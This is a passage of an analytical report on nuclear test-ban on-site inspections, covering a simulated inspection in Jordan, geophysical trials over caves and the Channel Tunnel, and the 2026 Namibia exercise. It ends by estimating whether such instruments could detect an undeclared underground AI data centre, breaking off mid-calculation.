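Maridia did all of this without openly breaking the treaty. The inspected state has the final say on access, and most of Maridia's excuses were reasonable on their own. Landowners have rights, heavy machinery can be dangerous in a quarry, and inspectors should not dismantle other people's pipes. The lost key meant that Maridia did not have to refuse entry. The inspectors could describe each delay in their report, but it would be hard to prove that any one was deliberate.

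Maridia could also have obstructed the inspection much more. Coxhead explains that his side did not try to block it because that would have looked like guilt. At area 18, where there was nothing to find, Maridia eventually let the inspectors do whatever they wanted on the surface. A guilty state has good reason to allow this at the wrong site, because it uses up days the inspectors could have spent at the right one.

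### The gas from the quarry

At area 29 the inspectors put tubes into the holes that the geoprobe had made and drew air from the soil overnight into a large balloon. They then compressed the air into a tank and took it to the laboratory at their base. The analysts found the radioactive gases xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37. An expert told Mackby that the amounts could count as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion.

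The argon was weaker evidence of a nuclear explosion than the xenon, because the quarry was in limestone, which is rich in calcium and so has more natural argon-37 than most rocks. Maridia had already blamed a medical isotope plant for the xenon that the monitoring stations detected. That explanation was less plausible for the xenon in the ground at the quarry, because a plume from a distant plant would have drifted over a wide area and should have left similar traces elsewhere. The best check would have been to sample soil gas at several places that weren't under suspicion, with the same equipment and on the same days.

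The inspectors also found iodine-131 at area 29. It is a product of nuclear fission with a half-life of eight days, but hospitals and hydrologists use it too. Maridia claimed that someone had spilled it during a groundwater study at the quarry. The team could have asked for the study's records, which should have shown who bought the iodine and when.

On 6 December the two sides signed a document setting out the preliminary findings, but Maridia still denied everything. Under the treaty, the member states would have decided whether to believe Maridia.

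Without the gas, the inspectors would have had only some suspicious visual signs, a possible aftershock and whatever the geophysical surveys found. A careful tester might leave inspectors with only that evidence, and they would then need geophysics to choose where to drill. The exercise did not test whether geophysics could do this.

### "Absolutely hopeless" to hide a test?

Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the exercise had shown the world that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". He added that the organisation had now mastered every part of the verification system. John Walker, who led the evaluation, was more careful and called the exercise a success "on its own terms".

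Walker's version is much easier to defend. The inspectors started with 1,000 square kilometres to search, chose the right quarry over a tempting alternative and collected evidence that their opponents struggled to explain. This was a better test than the one in Kazakhstan, which couldn't show whether inspectors would miss an explosion because there was none to find. IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that Gordon MacLeod, the exercise manager, compared the earlier exercise to a drive around the block and this one to the Autobahn.

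But the exercise was a single search for one imaginary explosion, and the organisers chose the location, the clues and the amount of gas so that it would be possible to find. To support Zerbo's claim, the CTBTO would need to know how often inspectors succeed when a competent tester has tried to leave no evidence, and one exercise with spiked samples cannot show that. Zerbo's claim also doesn't account for the possibility that the Council might never approve the inspection.

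The inspectors made mistakes even under these conditions. Experts who watched the exercise told Mackby that some team members had missed obvious signs, and that the team had underestimated travel times and hadn't studied the available data well enough to rule out unsuitable places in advance. A high-resolution camera failed on the first overflight, and some radiation detectors broke down. The experts suggested that staff should have run the equipment more often while it was in storage.

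They also thought that the team should have taken more samples and found the iodine sooner. The laboratory analysed three to five samples a day, so it could have handled only about 70 to 115 over the two inspection periods. Fixing these problems would have required more laboratory capacity or a better choice of where to take samples.

Exhaustion was another problem. Participants worked 12 to 14 hours a day. Malich wrote that some critical jobs depended on a single inspector and that there was too little time to debrief the field teams properly. The weekly day without fieldwork, which Malich called an artificial feature of the exercise, proved "invaluable" for reorganising. A real inspection could last four times as long, though the CTBTO could rotate its inspectors. The treaty's limit of 40 people makes it hard to have a spare specialist for every instrument.

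The team also had trouble handling its data. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who helped write the scenario, said during the exercise that the inspectors needed to upload and process information faster. Delays matter particularly in geophysics, because a crew that gets its results two days late may spend those two days surveying the wrong area.

The CTBTO spent much of 2015 reviewing the exercise, with an outside evaluation team, a workshop and seven expert meetings. According to its annual report for 2015, experts at one of the meetings found that the inspectors' information system needed to be more stable and to have better data-entry screens. The organisation used the lessons to prepare a development plan for 2016 to 2019 and a series of smaller exercises to check whether the changes worked.

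## Trials over known caves, tunnels and old test sites

A trial over a known cave or tunnel is better evidence of what geophysical methods can detect than an exercise with an invented scenario, because the void is real and the analysts can check their results against a map. Since 2019 the CTBTO has run such trials in Hungary, Austria, England and Slovakia. The clearest success came in 2023, when a crew on an English farm recorded seismic echoes from the Channel Tunnel, 90 metres below. The results over Austrian caves the year before were much fainter. The analysts knew in advance where each void was, so the trials mainly show whether inspectors could confirm a suspected cavity and are much weaker evidence that they could find one.

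### Caves as substitutes for explosion cavities

The gravity crew in Jordan could not test whether a gravimeter can detect an explosion cavity, because the site had none. Over a mapped cave, analysts can calculate the signal they should see and test the method by checking whether it appears.

In *S-wave reflection imaging of a tectonically determined cavern*, Labak, Kovacs and Hegedus (2020) argue that caves are reasonable substitutes for the cavities left by underground nuclear explosions because both combine an open space with rubble and cracked rock. They acknowledge that caves lack the effects of an explosion's heat and pressure. Caves also have no steel casing above them and no fresh aftershocks, so they test only the methods for finding the void itself.

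Nuclear test sites have real explosion damage, but it is decades old, and nobody has been inside most of the cavities to measure them.

### Early surveys in Nevada

American scientists started with the old test sites. *E-field-ratio telluric techniques applied to cavity detection for OSI operations*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes two surveys that compared natural voltages in the ground. The scientists expected cavities a few tens of metres wide, less than 300 metres down. They found unusually resistive ground where they expected the cavity, and could detect it even from a survey line that did not pass directly over it.

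This result is surprisingly strong, because an air-filled cavity 30 metres wide and 150 metres down should change the voltage by only about 0.1 per cent. If the test caused the anomaly at all, the source was probably something larger, such as the rubble chimney. According to the report, the surveys are strong evidence that the method can detect cavities and chimneys, but they do not establish its limits. To establish those limits, the scientists would also have needed to survey similar ground without a cavity and learn how often resistive patches occur naturally.

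By 2013 the US Department of Energy was funding a much broader programme at old underground test sites. *An Overview of Comprehensive Inspection Technologies Under Investigation* (2013) lists seismic, gravity, electrical and magnetic surveys, along with imaging and gas sampling, and says one aim is to combine the methods. Combining them helps when one method gives poor readings, as at Salut, where the steel casing spoiled some of the electrical readings but gravity and surface waves still showed clear anomalies.

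More recently, Kristekova and colleagues applied their background-vibration method to Tiny Tot, another Nevada test, about 111 metres down. They list the cavity's width and height as question marks and give the yield as 20 kilotons. That yield is almost certainly an upper limit, because the Nevada rules would have required a depth of about 330 metres for a test that large. At 111 metres, the depth formula allows only about 0.75 kilotons. The cavity's volume is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 20, so Tiny Tot is a poor target for checking any prediction.

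Many of the recordings were unusable because of faulty receivers or interference at most frequencies. The interference may well explain why Kristekova and colleagues analysed only the range from 17 to 24 hertz, compared with 5.5 to 30 hertz at a Hungarian cavern. But analysts who know where a cavity is, and can choose the frequencies after seeing the data, may pick a range in which it happens to stand out. The team sensibly tried four variations of its settings, but all four used the same frequency range.

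### The Great Cavern in Hungary

In September 2019 the CTBTO moved to a void with better-known dimensions, the Great Cavern near Felsőpetény in northern Hungary. This oval space in sandstone, discovered from a clay mine, is about 28 metres across, and its ceiling is roughly 70 metres below the surface. It is almost as wide as the cavity from a 1-kiloton test and less than half as far underground, so it is a fairly easy target.

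Kristekova, Kristek and colleagues (2020) report in *Detection of the deep cavern at the Felsopeteny, Hungary site* that almost 50 seismometers, placed about 50 metres apart in a square with sides of 400 metres, recorded background vibration for a week. The analysts located the cavern from these recordings. This was closer to a real search than the later trials, which surveyed along lines. However, at most one seismometer could have stood directly above the cavern, so the result depended on only a few instruments. Kristekova and colleagues now recommend returning to any anomaly with a denser grid.

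The method also needs measurements "around and over a suspected cavity", according to *Underground Cavities Due to UNE Using Seismic Ambient Noise* (2021). It is therefore better suited to checking a location than to choosing one.

Labak and colleagues surveyed the same cavern to a maximum depth of 250 metres, using an electric vibrator that produced S waves at 5 to 200 hertz. Together with resistivity measurements, the survey showed a clear pattern of fractured rock around the cavern. Such a pattern could help inspectors choose where to sample soil gas, even if the void itself did not show up.

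The cavern also provides a check on the gravity formula for a spherical void. For a radius of 14 metres, a centre 84 metres down and sandstone with a density of 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, the missing mass is about 25,300 tonnes. The predicted reduction in gravity directly above is:

Δg = 6.67 × 10^-11 × 25,300,000 / 84² = 2.4 × 10^-7 metres per second squared

This is 24 microgals, which a good field gravimeter should detect. The fractured rock that Labak and colleagues mapped may explain why Issawy measured a stronger gravity low than the void alone should produce.

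Such an excess affects an estimate of the cavern's width much less than an estimate of its volume. If the measured anomaly were twice the prediction, the calculated radius would be only 26 per cent too large. Using the depth of the ceiling instead of the centre would raise the prediction from 24 to 34 microgals.

Mathew, MacBeth and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced seismic waveform inversion for detection of underground cavities*, applied a more demanding seismic analysis to data from a known cavity in eastern Hungary. A computer adjusts a model of the ground until the model reproduces both the recorded waves and their arrival times. This can reveal layers that carry seismic waves slowly, hidden beneath faster ones, and the team reports that the technique can detect cavities.

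### Caves in the Austrian Alps

The Austrian trial, from 5 to 16 September 2022, had much harder targets. Crews surveyed a cave system in the limestone of the Ybbstal Alps, with voids 5 to 15 metres across at depths of 40 to 350 metres. It was the first trial of inspection methods in mountains, and the crews had severe problems with access. They surveyed along three lines, using a 1987 map of the caves.

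The table compares the survey lines with those at the Channel Tunnel the following year.

| Method | Austria, 2022 | Channel Tunnel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Active seismic | 600 and 575 m, sensors every 2.5 m | Two lines of 412.5 m, sensors every 1.5 m |
| Resonance seismometry | 1,010 and 777 m, recording for up to 7 days | 940 m, recording for up to 9 days |
| Resistivity tomography | 630 and 315 m, 64 electrodes | 1,016 and 635 m, 128 electrodes |
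| Electromagnetic | 480 m | None |
| Gravity | 205 m, stations every 5 m | 940 m, stations every 20 m |

*Test of On-Site Inspection Geophysical Techniques for deep Applications* (Koivisto, Gaya Pique and colleagues, 2023) also lists magnetic mapping among the methods used in Austria. Empty limestone caves give a magnetometer very little to detect, so it would not be surprising if magnetic mapping missed them.

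Resistivity gave the best results. Gaya Pique, Motschka and colleagues (2025), in *2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Non-Seismic Geophysical Techniques*, report "direct detection of some shallow caves", but Gaya-Pique and colleagues call them "possible shallow caves" in a caption on the accompanying poster. The word "some" also implies that the survey missed others, and calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many caves were within range.

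Even the shallow caves should have been difficult to detect. A spherical void 15 metres across, centred 40 metres down, would change the apparent resistivity by only 0.7 per cent, and the crew's error limit was 10 per cent. A long passage of the same width and depth, crossing the survey line at right angles, would change it by about 7 per cent. The anomalies therefore probably came from long passages, shallower voids or fractured rock around the caves. A compact explosion cavity would be harder to detect than a passage of the same width and depth.

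The 630-metre line was too short to detect the deepest caves. It was suited to a depth of about 110 metres, by the rule of thumb for four equally spaced electrodes. A target at 350 metres would need a line about 2 kilometres long, which would be hard to lay out on a mountainside.

Seismic surveys had a better chance of finding caves at depth. Koivisto and colleagues report "some indications of a deeper cave" in the reflection data. They also found a possible sign of the shallow caves in the surface waves, which they had used to estimate the speed of S waves near the surface. They were right to be cautious, because if P waves travel at 5 kilometres per second in the limestone, their wavelength at 50 hertz is 100 metres, almost seven times the width of the largest cave.

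On the first line, the crew also used its knowledge of where the caves were, striking the ground every 2.5 metres above them and every 5 metres elsewhere. Doubling the number of recordings improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 40 per cent if the noise is random. This is a good way to study a known cave, but inspectors looking for an unknown cavity would not know where to put the extra shots.

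The gravity measurements gave the worst results. The crew took twenty 30-second readings at each station and still had to discard the data from 70 of the line's 205 metres. The calculated anomaly for a 15-metre-wide void in limestone is about 20 microgals if the void is centred 40 metres down, but only 0.3 microgals at 350 metres. Gaya-Pique and colleagues list signs of caves in the resistivity and seismic data but none in the gravity data, and the trial led to a recommendation to test new gravity equipment.

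### The Channel Tunnel

The next trial, from 8 to 19 May 2023, was on much gentler ground at a farm in Folkestone, Kent. The targets were the Channel Tunnel's two rail tunnels, which are 7.6 metres in diameter, 30 metres apart and 90 metres deep in chalk marl, a soft mixture of chalk and clay. The crews knew where the tunnels were and ran two survey lines across them.

A vibrator shook the ground in 20-second sweeps from 6 to 160 hertz, with three sweeps at each point and 3 metres between points. Koivisto and colleagues report direct echoes from the tunnels in both P and S waves. This is the most convincing result from these trials, because the echoes came from the tunnels themselves rather than from a change in the surrounding rock.

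The soft rock probably helped by shortening the wavelengths. If S waves travel at 800 metres per second in the marl, their wavelength at 160 hertz is 5 metres, less than the width of one tunnel. P waves at the same frequency in the Austrian limestone would have a wavelength of about 31 metres. The tunnels are also long and smooth, and a survey line across them records echoes from their full width. An explosion cavity partly filled with rubble might produce much less distinct echoes.

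The gravity survey also worked better than in Austria. The crew used a newer spring gravimeter, the CG-6, and found an anomaly in the right place. Assuming a rock density of 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, the formula for a long tunnel predicts about 15 microgals for each rail tunnel and about 29 midway between them. The smaller service tunnel between the rail tunnels would add about 6. The predicted anomaly is well above the usual error of a good gravimeter and should be wide enough to cover about nine of the stations.

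Gaya-Pique and colleagues describe the measured anomaly as consistent with the tunnels, a claim about its position rather than its exact size. The position is useful evidence because an anomaly at a random point on the 940-metre line would lie within 50 metres of the tunnels only about one time in ten. The evidence would be weaker if the line had several similar dips and the analysts had picked the one above the tunnels.

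The two rail tunnels also produce a much larger anomaly than inspectors should expect from a small test. The 1-kiloton cavity at 183 metres would produce about 7 microgals, a quarter as much, so a crew that can detect the Channel Tunnel might still miss the cavity.

The crew took all 5,621 planned resistivity readings on each line and mapped the rock in detail, but Gaya-Pique and colleagues do not claim that the survey detected the tunnels. The longer line could reach the necessary depth, so the problem was probably that the tunnels had too small an effect. Together they should change the apparent resistivity by only about 0.7 per cent, and the crew's error limit was 3 per cent.

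Kristekova and colleagues also analysed background vibration above the tunnels and concluded from their four sites that the method has the potential to locate cavities. The Channel Tunnel is a difficult site for testing this, because extra vibration above the tunnels could come from passing trains rather than the voids. The team recommends avoiding frequencies that contain energy from human activity.

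The trial led the CTBTO to buy a new gravimeter and to develop new procedures for gravity surveys and software for predicting the signals of buried objects. *Workflows for rapid understanding of ACT and RES imaging potential* (2025) reports that the CTBTO also has semi-automated processing that quickly turns seismic recordings into a rough image. A team with only 32 days for active surveys could use such an image to decide whether a survey line is worth further work.

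### The Čachtická cave

The most recent trial took place at the Čachtická cave in western Slovakia from 29 September to 10 October 2025, according to the Slovak nuclear regulator (ÚJD SR, 2026). The cave has 3,865 metres of limestone passages with a vertical span of 110 metres, and most are fairly small, with occasional larger halls (Slovak Caves Administration, *Čachtická Cave*). The cave's location was not secret, since explorers had discovered it in 1956 and members of the Slovak Speleological Society observed the trial.

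CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that 13 experts from seven countries took part in the trial, along with six Slovak experts and CTBTO staff. They used active seismic surveys, resonance seismometry, resistivity tomography and spontaneous potential. The report describes the methods and the preparations for the next full exercise, but not which passages the crews detected or missed. The trial is therefore evidence that the crews could run these surveys, but not yet that the surveys can detect passages.

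The main new technique was distributed acoustic sensing, which the crews used for active surveys with substantial technical support from China. An instrument sends laser pulses down an optical fibre and measures the light that tiny flaws in the glass scatter back. A seismic wave stretches the fibre and changes this light, so one cable can replace hundreds of separate sensors. But a fibre mainly detects stretching along its own length. A P wave travelling straight up from a cavity hardly stretches a horizontal cable, so the crew might get a better signal from S waves or from waves arriving at an angle.

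The CTBTO also added spontaneous potential recently, buying the equipment in 2025. It classes the method as an electrical conductivity measurement under the treaty, which an inspected state could dispute. Water seeping through the cave's faults and cracks might well produce a signal, but that would not show that the method can detect a dry cavity.

Čachtická is a harder test than the Great Cavern in one respect, because its passages are small. Surveys that missed a passage 2 metres wide might still detect an explosion cavity 30 metres wide at the same depth. Finding most of the passages would be impressive, particularly if the analysts had not used the cave map.

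### From a known void to an unknown one

The table brings together the main results, including those from Salut. The analysts knew the target's position in every case.

| Method | Target | Depth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telluric | Nevada test cavities, tens of metres wide | Under 300 m | Resistive anomaly at the expected place |
| Gravity | Salut test, Nevada | About 600 m | Clear low |
| Background vibration | Tiny Tot test, Nevada | About 111 m | Uncertain; many recordings unusable |
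| Background vibration | Great Cavern, 28 m wide | 70 m to ceiling | Position identified |
| S-wave reflection with resistivity | Great Cavern | 70 m to ceiling | Fractured rock around the void mapped |
| Resistivity | Austrian caves, 5–15 m wide | 40–350 m | Some shallow caves, probably |
| Active seismic | Austrian caves | 40–350 m | Possible shallow caves and hints of a deeper one |
| Gravity | Austrian caves | 40–350 m | No cave reported; a third of the line discarded |
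| Active seismic | Channel Tunnel, two 7.6 m tubes | 90 m | Direct echoes |
| Gravity | Channel Tunnel | 90 m | Anomaly at the right place |
| Resistivity | Channel Tunnel | 90 m | Geology mapped; no tunnel detection claimed |
| Seismic and electrical | Čachtická cave, mostly small passages | Vertical span of 110 m | No detection results in the annual report |

These results suggest that a seismic line could give inspectors a good chance of detecting a void about 100 metres deep, at least in soft, even rock, if aftershocks or other evidence had already narrowed the search to the right few hundred metres. The Channel Tunnel trial supports Koivisto and colleagues' expectation that active seismic surveys would give the sharpest picture at depth. The trials are somewhat encouraging for detecting a 1-kiloton cavity at 183 metres, but none tested that case directly. Salut was deeper, but it was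 also a much larger explosion.

An unknown cavity is harder to find partly because of its shape. A tunnel that runs right across a square kilometre will lie under every survey line that crosses the square at right angles to it, while a cavity 30 metres wide would lie directly under only 3 per cent of those lines. The crew would not have to pass exactly overhead, because echoes can also arrive from the side, but they would need a second line to tell which side an echo came from.

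If a seismic line could detect a cavity up to 100 metres to either side, five parallel lines, each a kilometre long, would cover a square kilometre. With the Folkestone crew's settings, the vibrator would have to shake the ground for about 28 hours, not counting the time to lay out sensors, move between points and process the data. That is feasible for a small area. The largest inspection area would need 5,000 kilometres of lines, so seismic surveys depend on a narrowed search area as much as gravity surveys do.

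Detecting a cave counted as a success in the Austrian trials but would be a false positive in an inspection. The published results also show little about how often the methods indicate a void where the rock is solid.

A blind trial would help answer this. One team could collect data, including survey lines over solid rock, and give it to analysts without the map or coordinates. The organisers could then count the voids the analysts found, the ones they missed and their false detections. This need not involve another expensive expedition, since the posters on the 2022 and 2023 trials invite anyone interested in working on the data to get in touch.

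Trials would need several sites, though, because a method that finds only half of all cavities would still succeed at four out of four sites about one time in sixteen.

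## The 2026 exercise in Namibia

The CTBTO scheduled its third integrated field exercise for 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the Erongo Region of Namibia, a coastal desert with uranium mines. It was the first in twelve years and, with about 250 participants, the largest so far. Almost every geophysical method was nominally ready, although drilling was still only a concept. By early December, there were no public findings and no public list of the methods the inspectors had used. For now, the exercise shows what the organisation can bring to an inspection but provides very little evidence of what it can find.

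### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

The exercise was originally planned for Sri Lanka in 2025. CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* describes a plan for more than 180 participants and about 120 tonnes of equipment. CTBTO wanted a large, fairly remote area with moderate relief, some features worth inspecting, local logistical support and a government committed to the treaty. Sri Lanka met these conditions in July 2023 but withdrew in February 2025. Four young researchers in CTBTO's 2026 collection of fellowship papers write that the country's new government wanted to focus on domestic problems, including the economy.

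Namibia had offered in 2022 to host. According to CTBTO's annual report for 2025, staff reviewed the offer and found the area and facilities still suitable. The signatories authorised negotiations in May 2025, and Namibia confirmed in November that it would host, eleven months before the start. By then the plan had grown to around 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment (CTBTO, 2025).

The change of host also affected what the exercise could test. The Namib Desert is dry and open, like the sites in Kazakhstan and Jordan, so inspectors can spot a fresh track or a patch of scraped ground from a helicopter. Sri Lanka would probably have been greener and wetter. A state planning a secret test might well prefer a forest, and no full exercise has yet shown how inspectors would cope in one.

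Sri Lanka's withdrawal explains only one of the twelve years since the exercise in Jordan. The four researchers worry that long interruptions let expertise fade, and they call for regular smaller rehearsals, like the one the CTBTO held in Hungary in 2024. The organisation seems to share the concern, since Summers and Bramnik say one of the exercise's objectives is to check that it has kept its existing capabilities. At the end of 2025 it had 96 trainees and another 140 people on its roster of stand-in inspectors. Anyone who joined after 2014 could have completed the training without taking part in a full exercise.

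### Who took part and who paid

While the exercise was still running, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described it in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). He said that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were taking part, compared with 44 countries in Jordan. Asked whether they included Russians, Floyd replied, "Yes, of course!" So Russia was still helping to prepare for inspections three years after withdrawing its ratification.

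It is unclear whether Americans or Chinese took part. China gave substantial technical support to the cave trial in Slovakia a year earlier, so its absence would be surprising. The planned regional breakdown reserved 25 per cent of places for North America and Western Europe and 12 per cent for the region that includes China, but did not name countries.

The CTBTO's own staff were the largest group in the plan, at 32 per cent, or about 80 people. Its inspection division had only 33 fixed-term staff at the end of 2025, so most of the 80 would have had to come from other departments or work on short contracts. That is manageable for an exercise scheduled months ahead, but in a real crisis the same departments would also be busy analysing the suspicious event.

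The cost is uncertain too. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, puts it at 150 million Namibian dollars, or about $9 million at 17 to the US dollar. The lowest estimate for the Jordan exercise was $10.3 million. A bigger exercise would normally cost more, especially after twelve years of inflation, so the Namibian figure may leave out borrowed equipment or staff time. Canada, for example, agreed to provide two gamma-ray imagers and help pay for shipping.

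Money was tight. The CTBTO's 2026 budget was the same as in 2025, $139.3 million when a euro is counted as a dollar, as in the organisation's budget. With prices rising, this was a cut in real terms. Members were also slower to pay. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected 84 per cent of that year's dollar dues, down from 95 per cent a year earlier, and collection of euro dues had fallen similarly. If the dues matched the budget, about $13 million and €10 million were outstanding, together more than twice the reported cost of the exercise. The annual report does not say whether the shortfall led to any cuts in Namibia.

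### Which techniques were ready

In September 2025 Summers and Bramnik published a table of what would be available for the exercise. These are its entries for the geophysical methods and drilling:

| Method | Planned availability | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Aftershock monitoring | Full | Stations can transmit their data |
| Resonance seismometry | Partial | Borrows the aftershock equipment; no data processing |
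| Active seismic surveys | Full | A contractor supplies the source |
| Magnetic mapping | Full | A contractor supplies the airborne equipment |
| Gravity mapping | Full | None |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Full | None |
| Electrical measurements | Full | None |
| Drilling | Partial | Concept only |

This is a clear improvement on 2008, when the team tried neither gravity nor active seismic surveys, and on 2014, when it relied on governments for much of its equipment. Data transmission should be especially useful. If a rodent chews through a cable, as happened almost daily in Jordan, analysts at the base can see that the station has stopped transmitting and send someone to repair it.

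Equipment described as "fully available" may not all be used. The same table lists a "full set of 50 stations" for the team in Jordan, but the inspectors there installed only 18. Having the instruments also doesn't guarantee having people who can use them well. In 2025 the CTBTO ran an online course in aftershock analysis for 15 people, but its courses on active seismic surveys and geophysical software were still in development.

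For resonance seismometry, by contrast, inspectors could record the vibrations with ordinary seismometers, but the CTBTO had no system for processing the results. Crews practised the method in Slovakia a few weeks after the table appeared, but that alone would not have given the CTBTO a processing system.

Drilling is the most serious omission. If the gas from a test never reached the surface, inspectors without a drill could find the exact site and still be unable to prove the explosion was nuclear. Drilling is still only a concept thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, so describing it as "partially available" overstates its readiness.

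The CTBTO's own field detector for argon-37 was also still being designed at the end of 2025, so samples would have to go to a laboratory elsewhere. Only about 13 per cent of the argon-37 would decay during a week in transit, but the results might arrive too late to guide the survey crews.

The details above are all plans. The exercise did go ahead, as Hartman reported on 16 October that teams had started searching about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. No public account from Namibia identifies a geophysical method that the inspectors used. Inferring the methods from the table would be risky, because the CTBTO also planned gravity mapping for Kazakhstan but did not do it.

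### A nuclear test without explosives

Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) explains that the exercise would use an invented scenario and artificial data, with no explosives, nuclear material or radiation. Floyd said that the scenario's writers had placed physical evidence and other objects in the area. CTBTO's *Field support services and site preparation for IFE 26 in Namibia*, a call for bids, suggests that contractors helped prepare the sites.

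This was less realistic in two respects than the exercise in Jordan, where the organisers set off three chemical explosions and added radioactive gas to some samples. Artificial data can test whether analysts draw the right conclusions, but not whether the seismometers would have detected a weak aftershock or the laboratory a trace of xenon. The planted objects could have fairly tested magnetometers and radar, but they could hardly have included a deep explosion cavity.

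The Rössing uranium mine may have supplied some real explosions. If the mine was blasting while the seismic network was running, the CTBTO could use the mine's records of when and where each blast took place to check how accurately its analysts had located them. This would cost almost nothing and would test the network on events that were not staged for the exercise.

The four researchers suggest a more ambitious double exercise at the Russian and American test sites, Novaya Zemlya and Nevada, partly to attract attention and encourage talks about very small explosions. The sites have real cavities and rubble chimneys, which would test gravity and seismic surveys much better than another set of buried objects. Relations between the two governments make the exercise unlikely.

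### Uranium, salt and mines

The inspection area stretched from the Khan River and the Khan Mine to the Rössing Mine and the Valencia project, another uranium deposit. The Namib Times describes rocky ground, dry riverbeds and soil naturally rich in uranium. No radiation measurements from the exercise have been published, but the site would be difficult to inspect for basic physical reasons.

Uranium decays into other radioactive elements, including bismuth-214, which emits strong gamma rays at 609 kiloelectronvolts (a unit of energy). That is close to the 662 of caesium-137, a product of nuclear explosions. A common type of portable detector blurs each emission over about 45 kiloelectronvolts, so abundant bismuth could hide a small amount of caesium. Inspectors would need a detector with finer energy resolution. The Canadian imagers might also help by showing whether the radiation comes from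 a contaminated object or a whole hillside of ore.

Uranium can even produce xenon-133, the gas that inspectors treat as evidence of a test. Its atoms occasionally split on their own, and some of the fragments become xenon-133. In a tonne of rock containing 300 grams of uranium, about one atom of xenon-133 would decay every seven or eight seconds. Most of the xenon would stay trapped in the mineral grains, but some could reach the soil gas. Radon, another noble gas, would decay nearly 30 million times as often in the same rock, so the laboratory would have to separate it from the xenon very thoroughly.

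Repeat sampling would help to identify the source, because uranium keeps producing xenon, whereas xenon-133 from an explosion would fall to about a quarter of its original level in ten days. The weather also affects how much gas reaches the surface, so inspectors would need comparison samples from elsewhere, as they did in Jordan.

The soil also complicates the argon measurements. The four researchers describe the Namib's deposits as saline and rich in gypsum. Gypsum contains calcium, so it adds to the natural argon-37, as Jordan's limestone does.

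Radar can work very well or very badly in a desert. In dry sand with a conductivity of 0.1 millisiemens per metre and a permittivity of 4, absorption would weaken an echo from 10 metres down by less than 2 decibels. But the Namib has frequent fog, and damp salt conducts well. If half a metre of salty soil had a conductivity of 20 millisiemens per metre and a permittivity of 9, a radar signal would lose about 11 decibels passing down through it and back, leaving 8 per cent of its power. A radar crew might therefore see a buried pipe clearly in one place and miss an identical one a few hundred metres away.

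Resistivity surveys work poorly in dry sand because little current passes from the stakes into the ground. Crews can water the stakes to improve their contact with the ground. Groundwater under a dry riverbed could also appear as a long conductive anomaly, which an inspector looking for a disturbed water table would have to recognise as natural.

Mines can also cause false positives, from scrap metal to old workings, which are real voids. Removing a billion tonnes of rock from an open pit would reduce gravity by about 8 microgals even 5 kilometres away, if the centre of the missing mass were 150 metres lower than the survey crew. That is slightly more than the reduction directly above the cavity from a 1-kiloton test. The pit's effect changes slowly from place to place, so analysts could subtract most of it as part of the regional trend.

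All this makes Erongo a good place to practise, since a real violator could choose a uranium district for the same reasons. The more often the inspectors had to interpret their own measurements, the more they learned from the site. If the controllers replaced the laboratory results with artificial ones, the team may never have had to deal with the site's natural xenon and radon.

### What the evaluation needs to report

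Until the evaluation is public, nobody outside the exercise can judge whether the inspectors found the right site, or whether geophysics helped. To assess the methods, readers would need each crew's hits, misses and false detections. The number of seismic stations and the area each crew covered would show whether the surveys were fast enough for a real inspection. Readers would also need to know how much the controllers steered the team, since the plan allowed them to give it information to speed up or disrupt its work.

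The CTBTO used external evaluators in Namibia, as it did in Jordan. Reviewing the Jordan exercise took much of the following year, so a full assessment of Namibia may not be ready until late 2027. That assessment may not settle these questions, because the CTBTO has still not published detection rates for the targets it buried in Jordan.

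## What these instruments could detect of an underground data centre

An agreement to limit advanced AI would probably require states to declare their large data centres. If a state built an undeclared one underground, the test-ban treaty's instruments could help to expose it. A hall large enough to train a leading AI model would be easier to detect than the cavity from a small nuclear test, if inspectors were already above it. But they would have no epicentre to guide them there, and no measurement from the surface would show what the chips inside were doing.

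### A past event and a working building

A nuclear test happens at a particular moment and leaves an epicentre, aftershocks and radioactive gas for inspectors to look for. In Kazakhstan and Jordan, the inspectors had an estimated epicentre before they unpacked their equipment.

A data centre has no such moment to give inspectors a starting point. It runs for years, consuming electricity and giving off heat, and releases no radioactive gas. Inspectors would therefore not face their most pressing deadline, because radioactive xenon fades within weeks, whereas an excavated hall will still be there next year.

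Building the hall does produce seismic events. Crews who blast through rock might use a kilogram of explosive per cubic metre, or 60 tonnes for a hall of 60,000 cubic metres, divided among many small blasts. The arrays in Kazakhstan located blasts of only kilograms, so a network already in place could record the work. However, the signals would look much like those from building any other mine or tunnel, and the blasts would end with the excavation. The crews would also have to put 150,000 tonnes of rock somewhere, about 7,500 loads for a 20-tonne lorry. Satellites are more likely to detect this than the finished hall.

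A running data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which has to leave the hall. Removing 32 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 760 litres a second. Rock conducts heat so slowly that warmth from 100 metres down would take many decades to reach the surface. An infrared camera would therefore have to find where the warm water or air comes out.

### A hall for 20,000 chips

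The size of the hall depends on how much computing inspectors need to be able to detect. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that about 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips could perform 10^27 operations in two years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two proposed agreements that would forbid training runs above that total, and two others with limits 100 and 1,000 times lower.

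Parshall estimates that the 20,000 chips would draw 32 megawatts and take up at least 4,000 square metres, with over 1,000 more for cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate roughly 2,000 square metres for a site half as large, so the two estimates agree.

A hall 100 metres long, 40 metres wide and 15 metres high has the required 4,000 square metres of floor. If the surrounding rock has a density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, the missing mass, M, is 150,000 tonnes. With the hall's centre at a depth, z, of 100 metres, treating the missing mass as a single point gives:

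Δg = GM / z² = 6.67 × 10^-11 × 150,000,000 / 100² = 1.0 × 10^-6 metres per second squared

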